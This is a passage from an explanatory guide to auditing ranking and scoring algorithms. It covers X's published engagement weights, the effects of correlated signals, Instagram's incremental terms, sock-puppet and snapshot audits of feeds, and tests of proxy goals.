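Effective weight also puts the claim that one report cancels 468 likes in proportion. That claim mistakes one viewer's predicted probabilities for counts. What the two weights do imply is that if this viewer's chance of reporting a post rises by one in a thousand, the score falls by 0.234, as much as it would if their chance of liking the post fell by 46.8 percentage points. That is a steep penalty. Even so, if the chance of a report typically varies by only one in twenty thousand, as in the table, reports affect the order less than likes do. (*A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that actual reports could still hurt a post through other routes, such as moderation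 or the training of the model.)

Weights on predicted probabilities are easy to mistake for weights on actual counts. *X published the real rules of reach* explains that the score uses predictions, but then tells readers that one report outweighs many likes. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* described the 2023 formula as adding up actual likes and replies, but Li and Gao describe a model that predicted probabilities in that version too.

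X's weights are also a poor guide to what the company values. Both *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* cite a code comment, according to which the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. A predicted mute has a weight of −58.8 and a predicted block −31.2. From these numbers alone, an auditor can't tell whether X minds mutes more than blocks or just expects mutes to be rarer.

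### When signals overlap

Multiplying each weight by its spread treats every signal as if it varied independently. Real signals overlap, since a post that someone is likely to like is often one they are likely to click. If two signals have effective weights a and b and a correlation of r, the spread of their sum is

√(a² + b² + 2·r·a·b)

Suppose the effective weights a and b are both 0.025. With these weights fixed, the sum has a spread of 0.035 if the signals are uncorrelated, 0.049 if they correlate at 0.9, and only 0.011 if they correlate at −0.9, because they then mostly cancel.

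Overlap between signals can also make a removal test misleading. Suppose the score consists only of likes and clicks, with equal effective weights and a correlation of 0.9. If the auditor removes either one, the new scores still correlate at 0.97 with the old ones, because the remaining signal carries nearly the same information. An auditor who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters, though together they determine the whole order. If likes and clicks were uncorrelated, the new scores would correlate with the old ones at only 0.71.

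In another test, permutation importance, the auditor shuffles one signal's values among the posts and measures how much the result changes. In the same example, shuffling clicks cuts the correlation to 0.69, because each post now has a misleading click value, whereas before it had none. Shuffling is therefore better at revealing that the system uses clicks. However, it creates posts that would never exist, such as one that almost everybody will like and nobody will click. This does little harm in a plain weighted sum, but a complex model may behave unpredictably on combinations that were not in its training data.

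Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among the signals. The auditor removes the signals one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each signal's removal changes the result. Suppose a lender uses both missed payments and late fees. Removing either one alone changes 2 decisions in 100, because the other carries much the same information, but removing both changes 40. Each signal accounts for 2 changes if it is removed first and 38 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. The two values add up to the full 40 changes, most of which the auditor would miss by testing each removal separately.

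The equal split is a convention, though, and it doesn't show that the lender could drop late fees with little effect as long as it kept missed payments. The result also depends on how the auditor fills in a missing signal. Suppose a lender's formula uses income but not postcode, and the two are correlated. If the auditor estimates the missing income from the postcode, the postcode gets some credit even though the formula doesn't use it. If the auditor fills in incomes at random, the postcode gets no credit, but some of the resulting applicants may be unrealistic. Thirty signals have over a billion possible combinations, so auditors usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders.

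An auditor therefore has to choose a test that fits the question. Removing one signal shows what would happen if the operator deleted it and changed nothing else. To find out whether the system depends on a kind of information, such as payment history, the auditor should simultaneously remove all the signals that carry it. None of these tests shows whether a weight is good.

### One weight that hides two priorities

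Even a signal that the auditor has isolated can combine two things. Instagram's feed score is also a weighted sum of predictions, and Chen and colleagues at Meta, its owner, split each prediction into two parts. The habitual part, or baseline, is what this viewer, post or request would produce anyway, and the incremental part is how far this particular post exceeds that baseline. Much of the like prediction is habit. Its rank correlation with how often the viewer had liked posts in the past was 0.69.

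Suppose one person's chance of liking a post ranges from 10% to 30% across their feed, while another's ranges from 1% to 3%. If likes have a weight of 0.5, they can move two posts' scores apart by up to 0.10 in the first feed and 0.01 in the second. Likes therefore have about ten times as much influence relative to the other signals in the first feed, even though their weight is the same in both.

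Instagram deals with this by keeping the original prediction p and adding the increment Δ as a second term with its own weight:

contribution to the score = w₁·p + w₂·Δ

In one version, Δ is p minus the baseline, or zero if p is below the baseline. For a viewer who likes 20% of posts, a post with a 24% chance of a like gets an increment of 0.04, and a post with a 16% chance gets zero. Without the cutoff at zero, adding Δ would have the same effect on the ranking as a larger weight on p, because the baseline is the same for all of one viewer's posts.

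Chen and colleagues then ran a removal test of six of these incremental terms on live users, because a replay can't show how people respond to a changed feed. For each signal, randomly chosen groups of users got a feed that used only the original prediction, only the incremental term, both, or neither. The table shows results for two of the six, compared with the group that had neither term.

| Signal | Result measured | Prediction only | Increment only | Both |
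|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time spent | Time on the feed | +0.203% | +0.196% | +0.353% |
| Predicted time spent | Posts shown | −0.103% | +0.773% | +0.639% |
| Predicted sharing outside Instagram | Such shares | +31.32% | +43.63% | +58.97% |

The original time prediction made people spend longer on slightly fewer posts. The increment, which compares a post's predicted time with the average time people spend on that post, also raised time on the feed, but it showed people more posts and shifted the mix towards photos and shorter material. If Instagram had used a single weight for predicted time, an auditor could not have told from it how much the company was pursuing long viewing and how much it was pursuing variety.

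The sharing results show overlap in a real system. The prediction term alone raised shares by 31% and the increment term alone by 44%, but together they raised shares by 59%, less than their 75% sum. Their Shapley values are about 23 percentage points for the prediction and 36 for the increment.

Chen and colleagues judged 13 results across the six signals. In 11 of them, the feed with both terms did better than either single-term feed, though some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison favoured the combination because they did not retune the weights for the groups that had only one term. They also picked terms that had already passed Instagram's launch tests, so the results don't show how often such a split would help with an untried signal.

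Two of their findings should make auditors cautious about relying on a single test. Instagram had added one term because it raised the number of times people opened the app by 0.066%. After Instagram had retuned the other weights for eight weeks, adding that term raised the number by only 0.009%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had also used logs to measure how closely each prediction followed the viewer's habits, as a simple guide to which signals were worth splitting. Sharing outside Instagram ranked ninth out of ten on this measure, but splitting it brought clear gains in the live test. They concluded that such a statistic can help in choosing what to test but shouldn't be used to rank the signals by importance.

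### What X has published since 2023

Meta's researchers could run such tests because they control the system. Outsiders who want to audit X depend on what the company publishes, which has changed several times.

Twitter, now X, released its ranking code in March 2023. The company's public repository, *the algorithm*, lists the services that find candidate posts, two ranking models and the visibility filters. The main code gave every weight as 0.0 because the company kept the real weights in a separate file. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an individual's guide to the code, explains that the zeros were placeholders and that the company could set each weight anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 without releasing new code. The placeholders may be why a newsletter, *X just open sourced its algorithm*, later stated that the 2023 weights had never been public.

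Outsiders had Twitter's weights but not the trained model or the data. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, argued that the code revealed little without the model and data. It added that Twitter had just raised the price of researchers' data access to about $500,000 a year.

On 20 January 2026, X released the code of a new system built around a model based on Grok and promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The release did not include the weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist, told Engadget that people drawing lessons from the release about how to get more reach could not have learned them from the code. A commentator in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz HBI, argued that X's owner does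 not need to write his political views into the code if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. If that's right, the bias would be in the predictions, and a list of weights would not reveal it.

The next update in X's notes is dated 15 May, more than sixteen weeks later. It still omitted the weights, but it included the scoring formula, a list of 15 predicted actions and a small trained model, so outsiders could run the whole process from finding posts to ranking them.

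X published them on 13 August 2026, in a release that TechCrunch described as 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, according to Kumari. The table compares some of them with the 2023 values, which come from Li and Gao, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and the blog of PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media software.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
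| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75.0 | none listed |
| Quote | none listed | 5.0 |
| Copying the link | none listed | 20.0 |
| Following the author | none listed | 4.0 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Mute | −74 (shared) | −58.8 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (shared) | −43.2 |
| Block | −74 (shared) | −31.2 |

Anyone can check the August values in X's public repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, and *X published the real rules of reach* gives the name and line number of the copied-link setting. Its list matches *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Li and Gao wherever they overlap, and Social Media Today gives the same four negative weights, rounded. This agreement is good evidence that people copied the file correctly. Since X keeps editing the file, an auditor should record the date and version with each value.

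In October 2026, X's owner announced new models, including the one trained to find posts that people read to the end. The announcement didn't explain how much influence the new models would have relative to each other or to the existing signals.

Much of the system remains unpublished. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists as absent the production model's learned parameters, the instructions X gives Grok for classifying posts, the advertising auction, and the method for building a viewer's history. Several severity thresholds for violations appear as 9.99, apparently to conceal the real numbers. X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to Kumari, the company said publishing them would help people evade the rules.

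Outsiders therefore know X's nominal weights but not its effective weights, because they can't see how much the production model's predictions vary. They could run removal tests on the small model from May using the August weights, but the spreads of its predictions may be quite different from the production model's.

### A reconstruction of X's ranking

Li and Gao worked instead with the version of X's ranker that they had trained on posts about the 2024 US election. The collection held about 40 million posts. They labelled a post's credibility by the news sites it linked to, and could label only 2.2% of the posts. Their model has the same general structure as X's 2023 ranker, but it uses 18 input features where X's used several thousand, and it predicts only replies, reposts, likes and quotes. Twitter had published no weight for quotes, so they chose 2.0.

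They put this model into a simulation in which a post's score determines how many times users see it, and simulated users respond at random according to the predicted probabilities. They adjusted the simulation until its reply counts resembled the real ones. Its distribution of views was also fairly realistic. Among labelled original posts, low-credibility posts got 22.1% of the simulated views, compared with 20.6% of the actual views.

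Then they tried 2,083 sets of weights, covering the possible ways of dividing weight among the four actions, and kept everything else the same. For each set, they took the average exposure of low-credibility posts and subtracted that of high-credibility posts. Compared with the 2023 weights, 74.3% of the sets shifted this difference in favour of low-credibility posts.

They compared these results with a different scoring rule, which reduces a post's score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. This rule shifted the difference against low-credibility posts by about 38 exposures per post, in a simulation where a post with a middling score gets about 100 exposures. Only 1.0% of the weight settings produced at least half that shift. The best setting produced 74.6% of it by putting all the weight on quotes, which would create a very different feed. Among settings that kept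 the order of posts close to the 2023 order, the best produced 24.3% of the shift.

X's August 2026 weights made no detectable difference. The estimated shift was 0.8 exposures in favour of low-credibility posts, with a standard error of 0.71. The average predictions Li and Gao report suggest a reason. In their model, replies supply roughly four-fifths of a typical score at the 2023 weights, but only about half at the 2026 weights, where quotes supply nearly another quarter. If posts that attract replies also tend to attract quotes, which seems likely, the change mostly moved weight between overlapping signals.

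Li and Gao describe a shift against low-credibility posts as "narrowing" a gap, which could mislead readers. In the real data, low-credibility posts already got about a third as many views per post as high-credibility ones. The threshold rule pushed them further down, widening the gap.

For an auditor, the form of the scoring rule can matter more than its weights. In a weighted sum, enough expected likes can always make up for a lack of expected replies, and changing the weights changes only how many likes that takes. A threshold limits how far one signal can make up for another. An audit that compared weights line by line could miss the addition of a threshold, or treat it as a minor setting.

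The simulation has no reports, mutes or copied links, so it could not test the largest numbers in the new list. Its users don't change their habits when the feed changes, and the model doesn't learn from how they respond. The credibility labels apply to news sites, not individual claims. When Li and Gao checked 400 posts that a language model had rated for misleading claims, the threshold rule did not demote the posts rated misleading more than the others.

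### Checking that X runs the published code

All these methods depend on the published code and weights being the ones in use. X let outside researchers review the August code before publication, according to Kumari, but reading code can't show what a company's servers are running. Weights are especially hard to confirm because X can change them without changing the code, and may give different users different values during a test.

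An inspector on X's premises could check whether a published file matches the one on the server by comparing their digital fingerprints, short strings calculated from each file that change if even one character of the file changes. If the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. The inspector would have to do this file by file, since X has withheld parts of the system, and would need a separate record of the weights in force at the time.

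Replay is a more direct check. The auditor picks logged requests at random, recalculates their scores from the published code and weights, and compares the results with the scores in the log. If 3,000 requests all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one request in a thousand differs. X would have to supply its production model for this, though the auditor could run it on X's machines without taking a copy.

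The log could be incomplete or false. To check, the auditor could ask volunteers to record their feeds at certain times, without telling X who the volunteers are, and only afterwards request the logs for those accounts. If the logged order differs from what the volunteers saw, the log is not a reliable record of the feed.

X offers some of its users a much more limited check. Its Under the Hood page, which Kumari describes as a pilot, lets a random selection of eligible users see and download the labels that may limit their accounts' visibility. To be eligible, an account must be at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month. A user can compare those labels with the published filtering rules, but the page doesn't show the predictions or weights behind any post's score.

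## Estimating weights from outside the system

Most auditors have no access to code, settings or logs, but they can see what a system shows people and can sometimes change its inputs. Outsiders need this kind of evidence even on X, where the weights are public. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* points out that X's ranking also uses private data about each viewer, so nobody outside can rerun it.

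Researchers have four main ways to collect evidence.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | One behaviour, such as liking fitness videos | The account's age, location, browser and earlier history | The feed before and after |
| Donated data | Whatever real people happen to do | Nothing, so researchers adjust for differences afterwards | Each post shown, its position and the person's response |
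| Matched pairs | One signal | Everything else about the two accounts, posts or applicants | The difference between the two results |
| Repeated snapshots | Votes, comments and age, as posts gain them naturally | The page and the time between snapshots | Each post's rank and visible signals |

### Collecting the evidence

A scripted test account, often called a sock puppet, is run by a program. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a way to test whether YouTube reacts to what people read on other sites. Every account starts with an empty browser profile and watches one sports video. Then, once a day for five days, the program visits 20 news articles from a particular political or misinformation category and records YouTube's homepage. Only the category differs between groups of accounts, so a consistent difference between their homepages would suggest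 that the articles caused it.

An account's history affects its later recommendations. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, therefore used each account only once. It also kept four kinds of recommendation separate: the homepage, search results, autoplay, and the suggestions beside a video.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes how researchers gave accounts a political leaning by having them search for and watch partisan channels. Before comparing the order of comments under the same test videos, they checked each account's recommended videos to see whether TikTok had detected the leaning. This check is easy to forget, but without it, identical comment sections could mean either that TikTok ignores politics when it orders comments or that it hadn't detected the leaning.

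Scripted accounts behave more predictably than people do. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents run the accounts instead. This may make the accounts more lifelike, but an agent that makes its own choices is harder to rerun exactly.

Donated data comes from people who let researchers record their feeds, often through a browser extension. It shows what real users get, but volunteers may not be typical, and researchers can't study kinds of users who haven't volunteered. A volunteer's history also reflects earlier recommendations, so it is hard to separate what the person wanted from what the platform had already shown them. Test accounts avoid that problem. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that test accounts can show an algorithm's baseline, before any real user's activity affects it.

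Researchers should save the feed when they see it. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the companies' research data services returned later (at least four months later for TikTok). By then, some posts could have disappeared because of deletions, moderation or changed privacy settings.

A matched pair is two cases that differ in one respect. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) copied TikTok test accounts after a shared first run to try different feed controls on accounts with the same history. Identical pairs are also useful, because a platform that tests settings on live users, as LinkedIn did, may give two identical accounts different weights. A difference between matched accounts is evidence only if it is larger than the usual difference between identical ones.

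Matched pairs work especially well on a simple score with a cut-off. Suppose an auditor can submit test applications to the invented lender from the earlier example, without knowing that it subtracts 40 points for each missed payment and 1 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use. With no missed payments, the lender approves applicants who use up to 60% of their limit. With one missed payment, it approves them only up to 20%. A missed payment therefore costs as much as 40 percentage points of credit use. The auditor has found the exact ratio of the two weights from nothing but approvals and refusals. (Real lenders check payment records, so this test would need the lender's cooperation.)

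### Recovering weights from order

A feed gives no approvals or refusals, but it does show which of two posts comes first. A logistic model turns this into estimated weights. For posts i and j in the same feed at the same moment,

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

D = b₁·(x₁ᵢ − x₁ⱼ) + b₂·(x₂ᵢ − x₂ⱼ) + …

Each x is a visible signal, such as the number of comments, and each b is the weight the auditor wants to estimate. If D is zero, the two posts are equally likely to come first. The odds that post i comes first are e^D, so if two posts differ by one unit of a single signal, that signal's b is the natural logarithm of the odds.

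Suppose an auditor collects 600 pairs of posts from an invented feed and measures each signal in doublings, so that an increase of one unit means twice the count.

| How the two posts differ | Pairs | Post with more is higher | Odds | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One has twice the recent comments, with equal votes | 300 | 200 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| One has twice the recent votes, with equal comments | 300 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

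A doubling of votes counts twice as much as a doubling of comments. The auditor can test this on new pairs in which one post has twice the votes and the other has four times the comments. The model predicts an even split. If the posts with more votes win 70% of the time, a plain weighted sum doesn't describe this feed well, perhaps because it has a threshold like the one in Li and Gao's simulation.

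Real pairs usually differ in several signals at once, so the auditor uses software to find the set of b values that makes all the observed orders together most probable. The estimate is imprecise even in this simple example, where the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 3.2. That interval also assumes the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same feed aren't, because one unusual post can appear in many of them.

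### Why order gives only ratios

*Uncovering Influence Cookbooks* (2016) notes, in discussing how to reverse-engineer rankings, that different scores can produce the same ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine the scores. For example, weights of 1 and 2 give the same order as weights of 10 and 20.

The logistic model returns definite values, such as 0.69 and 1.39, but these measure the weights relative to the randomness in the auditor's data. If a second auditor recorded the same feed with half as much random error, the estimates would be about 1.39 and 2.77, and their ratio would still be 2. Auditors should therefore compare ratios when they compare two audits, or the same feed in two different years, because a rise in every b at once may mean only that the data had less random error.

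If the order involved no randomness, the model would have no best-fitting value of b, because larger values would always fit the data better. Each pair of posts would instead set a limit on the ratio of the two weights. In the earlier example from X, post A comes ahead of post B only if a reply carries less than 12 times the weight of a like. Suppose another post, with a 6% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply, comes ahead of A, which has a 10% chance of a like and a 1.0% chance of a reply. Then a reply must carry more than 8 times the weight of a like. Together, the two pairs put the ratio between 8 and 12, and more pairs could narrow that range.

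Outsiders can't estimate X's weights from the predicted probabilities, because they can see a post's existing likes and replies but not those probabilities. A weight estimated from the existing counts may differ greatly from the nominal weight.

### Unseen signals and different viewers

A visible signal can also get credit or blame that belongs to a signal the auditor can't see. In a simple linear model, the estimate is roughly

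estimated weight = true weight + (weight of the unseen signal × its change per unit of the visible signal)

Suppose a feed gives a weight of 0.2 to each doubling of upvotes and −1 to a hidden measure of how many viewers have already seen the post. If that measure rises by 0.5 with each doubling of upvotes, the auditor's estimate of the upvote weight is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This suggests that upvotes lower a post's score, even though the feed gives them a positive weight. More data would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

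Personalisation causes a different error. Suppose half the viewers get a feed that puts the post with more comments first 80% of the time, and the other half get one that does so 20% of the time. When the data are pooled, the post with more comments comes first in half of all pairs, so the estimated weight of comments is zero, even though comments strongly affect the order of every viewer's feed. An auditor with enough data from each viewer can estimate weights for each one, or at least for groups of viewers who use the platform differently.

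### Snapshots of Reddit's popular feed

Reddit's r/popular page avoids the personalisation problem because everyone gets the same posts in the same order. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded the page's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They collected 134,661 posts and analysed a random 10,000, which came from 694 communities and appeared in about 1.5 million snapshots. Posts stayed at one rank for 7.5 minutes on average, or nearly four snapshots, so the number of independent observations is much smaller than 1.5 million.

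They used separate regressions to estimate the odds that a post which had reached the top 50 would still be there in the next snapshot, and where a post landed when it changed rank. They measured the new rank on a hidden scale where negative numbers mean a higher place. The table shows the result of doubling each signal while the other measured signals stay the same.

| Signal that doubles | Odds of staying in the top 50 | Shift on the hidden scale |
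|---|---|---|
| Votes in the past 10 minutes | +161% | −0.081 |
| Total comments | +92% | −0.053 |
| Comments in the past 10 minutes | +19% | −0.062 |
| Age of the post | −39% | +0.163 |
| Score (upvotes minus downvotes) | −48% | +0.132 |

The numbers on the hidden scale have no unit, so only their ratios are meaningful. Doubling a post's age pushes it down about as far as quadrupling its recent votes pushes it up. But age varies less between posts than recent votes do. Multiplying each number by the typical spread of its signal, as for an effective weight, gives about 0.12 for age and 0.13 for recent votes.

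The two regressions give different estimates of how much votes matter compared with comments. On the hidden scale, doubling recent votes counts 1.3 times as much as doubling recent comments. For staying in the top 50, the ratio is 5.5 (after converting both percentages to log odds). If the regressions had recovered the weights in Reddit's formula, these ratios should have been much closer.

The result for score is even stranger, since it seems unlikely that Reddit demotes posts because people upvote them. Chan and colleagues suggest that score is correlated with something they didn't measure, as in the invented example of upvotes and viewers who have already seen the post. Their models also left most of the variation unexplained, with an R² of 0.23 for staying in the top 50 and 0.04 in another regression for whether a post would move up, move down or stay put. The models didn't account for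 the strength of the posts competing for the same places.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because comments raise a post's rank and a high rank brings more comments. Chan and colleagues therefore compared snapshots that seemed about equally likely to get a burst of comments, given the post's age, title, rank, time at that rank and earlier comments. Posts that got more than 11 comments in ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up next, and 18% higher odds of staying in the top 10. They found little evidence of an effect on staying in the top 25 or top 50. In the other direction, moving up by at least one rank increased the rate of new comments by 8%.

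The matching helps, but the listed matching characteristics don't include votes, which were among the strongest predictors in the regressions. A burst of votes could both lift a post and bring in people who comment, so some of the apparent effect of comments may be an effect of votes.

The matching changed one of the main findings. Chan and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which relied on regression alone, reported that posts with a larger share of toxic or removed comments had better odds of staying near the top, and warned that the results could not rule out deliberate promotion of antisocial content. In the final version, the matched comparison found no meaningful effect of these comments on movement up or down, but posts where such comments made up at least 31% of recent comments had 13% higher odds of staying in the top 10. The abstract omits this result and says there was no significant evidence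 that such comments help posts stay on the feed longer.

### What platforms do after a like or a follow

Snapshots can't show how a personalised feed reacts to its user. To study those reactions, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 80 test accounts on each of YouTube, X and Reddit in late May and early June 2024, which they report in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*.

Each account performed one kind of action, such as liking posts, on three topics: the Kansas City Chiefs football team, elections and fitness. Different groups took the topics in different orders, so that no topic always came first. Within a topic, an account repeated the action on five search results, waiting 20 minutes each time, and recorded its homepage after each one. All the accounts began by liking recipes, because new accounts on X and YouTube otherwise had empty homepages. They liked recipes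 again between topics to weaken the effect of the previous topic. Control accounts only liked the recipes.

The researchers sorted about 386,000 posts into topics and calculated how much the tested topic's share of the homepage changed, compared with the change in the control accounts. The table gives their averages in percentage points. An asterisk marks results they found statistically significant.

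| Action | YouTube | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the topic | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Search and open a result | 17.5* | 0.6 | 4.2* |
| Search, open and like or upvote | 21.3* | 2.7 | 3.3* |
| Follow an account or subscribe to a channel | 4.3* | 2.6* | not tested |
| Join a community | not tested | 0.4 | 21.7* |

Habib and colleagues conclude that YouTube is very sensitive to likes, but an account had to open a video before it could like it. Opening alone raised the topic's share by 17.5 points, and the like added only about 4 more. On Reddit, upvoting added nothing to the effect of opening a post. Joining a community had by far the largest effect there, and it is hard to attribute that result to anything else.

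Smaller differences in the table are less reliable because each combination of action and topic had 12 accounts, and the averages don't exactly match the results for the separate topics. For following on X, a plain average of the three topics would be 4.2, but the table gives 2.6. The comparison with the control accounts is also flawed because, according to the formula in the paper, the researchers measured the change in those accounts' cooking posts, not in their posts about the tested topic. If election news had become more common for everyone that week, it would have looked like an effect of the accounts' behaviour.

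On X, following football accounts raised the prominence of posts from those accounts by 19.7 points, while following political accounts raised it by only 2.7 points. Habib and colleagues see this as evidence that X was giving political content lower priority, though they can't tell whether this was deliberate. A special rule, a filter or a model that predicted new users would ignore politics could each have produced this result.

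The experiment measured how a viewer's past likes change what they see later, so none of these numbers is a weight in X's scoring rule. That change depends on the weights, but also on which candidate posts the system selects and on the model's predictions. A platform could give predicted likes a high weight and still react slowly to a new user's likes.

### When test accounts don't resemble real users

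Researchers who use test accounts have to decide how many people each account follows and how far it scrolls. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested how much these choices matter. They built a simulated version of Twitter for the test because nobody outside the company knew the right answer for the real one.

Volunteers donated data through the researchers' browser extension, Horus, which recorded more than 16.7 million appearances of tweets in the volunteers' feeds, along with 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. The researchers used this data to train models to predict whether a given user would like or retweet a given tweet. They then simulated 15 days of feeds for 6,363 real French accounts, once with tweets ranked by the sum of the two predictions and once with the newest tweets first.

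| Simulated test accounts | Median tweet age, newest first | Median tweet age, ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 to 100 accounts | 2 h 46 min | 4 h 47 min |
| Follow as many accounts as real users do | 47 min | 4 h 31 min |
| Read 10 tweets per session | 25 min | 4 h 29 min |
| Read 50 tweets per session | 1 h 7 min | 4 h 31 min |

An auditor using accounts that follow few others would conclude that tweets in the ranked feed are 1.7 times as old as those in the newest-first feed. With realistic accounts, the ratio is 5.8. The ranked feed is nearly the same in both cases, but the newest-first feed changes because people who follow many accounts always have fresh tweets available. The ratio also falls from about 11 to 4 as sessions get longer, again because the newest-first feed changes.

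Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a 2021 audit by Bartley and colleagues that used four pairs of accounts, with one account in each pair on the ranked feed and the other on the chronological feed. The matched design was good, but every account followed fewer than 60 others, while three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. The median session in the Horus data was 30 tweets, which would be a sensible default for future audits on desktop computers.

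The simulation also shows how pooling different viewers can mislead an auditor. The scoring rule had no term for politics, yet across all users, ranking by engagement showed tweets by far-right members of the French parliament 69.6% more often than the newest-first feed did. From that figure alone, an auditor could easily report that the algorithm favoured the right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated users by political leaning, they found that the ranking mostly favoured politicians whom each group already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party.

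Far-left users also saw up to twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians. The researchers could explain this only after adding a second scale, for hostility to elites, on which those users and politicians were close together. An audit that measured only left and right would have missed this similarity.

The choice of what to count can reverse a finding. For far-left users, ranking raised total views of tweets from members of the left-wing party LFI by 34%, but lowered the number of users who saw at least one such tweet by 10%. Both figures are correct, so auditors should decide which one answers their question before they look at the data.

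(The simulation leaves out a lot. Its feeds contain only tweets from accounts that the user follows, and its models don't learn from how users respond. The sizes of these effects on the real Twitter could be quite different.)

### Repeating an audit after the system has changed

An outside audit describes the system at one time, and its findings may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce audits by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues, and part of a third audit. The overall findings had changed significantly. The researchers had to keep rewriting their code because TikTok was changing. The earlier papers also had not always described their methods fully enough to copy.

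This makes it hard to say why the findings changed. TikTok may have altered its algorithm, or the new test accounts may have behaved differently from the old ones. Audits of YouTube have the same problem. Habib and colleagues note that early test-account audits found YouTube recommending fringe far-right videos disproportionately, while later work held users' own choices more responsible. They attribute the shift partly to better methods and partly to changes in YouTube's algorithm, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

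Auditors can separate changes in the platform from changes in their method by repeating the old method exactly alongside any new one. Suppose a 2024 audit found that following an account raised its topic's share of the feed by 4 points, and a 2026 audit with more realistic accounts finds 9. If the auditor also runs the 2024 script in 2026 and gets 4 again, the difference comes from the method. If the old script now gives 9, the platform has probably changed. This requires auditors to publish their code, search terms, waiting times and account settings, and to keep the recorded feeds.

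Sometimes an earlier audit's method no longer works. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* notes that YouTube's data service has removed features that made many audits possible. Pushshift, the archive from which Chan and colleagues took their Reddit comments, has also closed. An auditor could still take snapshots of r/popular but would have to collect the comments another way.

### What outsiders can prove

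Whether an auditor needs inside access depends on the claim they want to make.

| Claim | Evidence from outside | What inside access adds |
|---|---|---|
| A user's action changes their later feed | Strong, if test accounts differ only in that action | Which stage of the system reacts |
| One visible signal affects the order more than another | Moderate, since an unseen signal may be responsible | Every signal's value for each ranked post |
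| A predicted reply has a weight of 5 | None from the order alone | The weights in force at that time |
| The system changed between two dates | Strong, if the method stayed the same | The exact change and who approved it |
| The company intended the result | Weak | Proposals, test results and refusals |

Outside evidence is often enough to contradict a company's claims. If an operator says a "not interested" button reduces similar videos, but many repeated tests on matched accounts show no reduction, the auditor can report the problem without the code. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that such independent tests can also check the audit reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from very large platforms.

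It is much harder to show from outside that a signal has no effect. Suppose an auditor finds 300 pairs of posts that differ only in whether the author has a paid checkmark, and the post with the checkmark comes first in exactly 150. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 56%. In the invented feed where doubling recent votes gave odds of 4 to 1, the checkmark could have up to a sixth of that effect. An auditor with inside access could check this directly with a removal test.

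## Checking whether the signals stand for the intended goal

An auditor could recover every weight in a scoring rule, confirm that the operator derived each one correctly, and still approve a system that optimizes for the wrong goal. Most systems optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator wants. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may predict their medical bills, and a feed operator that wants satisfied users may predict clicks. If the proxy is poor, more accurate predictions and better-tuned weights only make the system better at optimizing that proxy.

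### The equal-score test

Auditors can test a proxy by comparing cases that the system scored the same. If a health score measures need, patients with equal scores should be about equally ill, whatever group they belong to. The test has six steps:

1. Write down the goal, and choose an outcome that measures it as directly as possible.
2. Collect past cases, with their scores and what happened afterwards.
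3. Sort the cases into narrow bands of equal score.
4. Within each band, compare the intended outcome between groups, such as men and women or two regions.
5. Repeat the comparison with the training outcome, which is what the model learned to predict.
6. If there is a gap near the cut-off, work out how many decisions would change without it.

In symbols, there is no gap between groups A and B if

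E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]

where Y is the intended outcome, R is the score and E means the average.

Step 5 helps locate the fault. If groups with equal scores match on the training outcome but differ on the intended one, the model predicts its target well and the operator picked the wrong target. If they differ on both, the predictions are also wrong for at least one group.

The auditor needs to know the intended outcome for cases on both sides of the cut-off. Lenders usually don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The decision can also change the outcome. If patients with high scores get extra care, they may be healthier a year later because of it.

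### A health score that predicted spending

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues ran this test on a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

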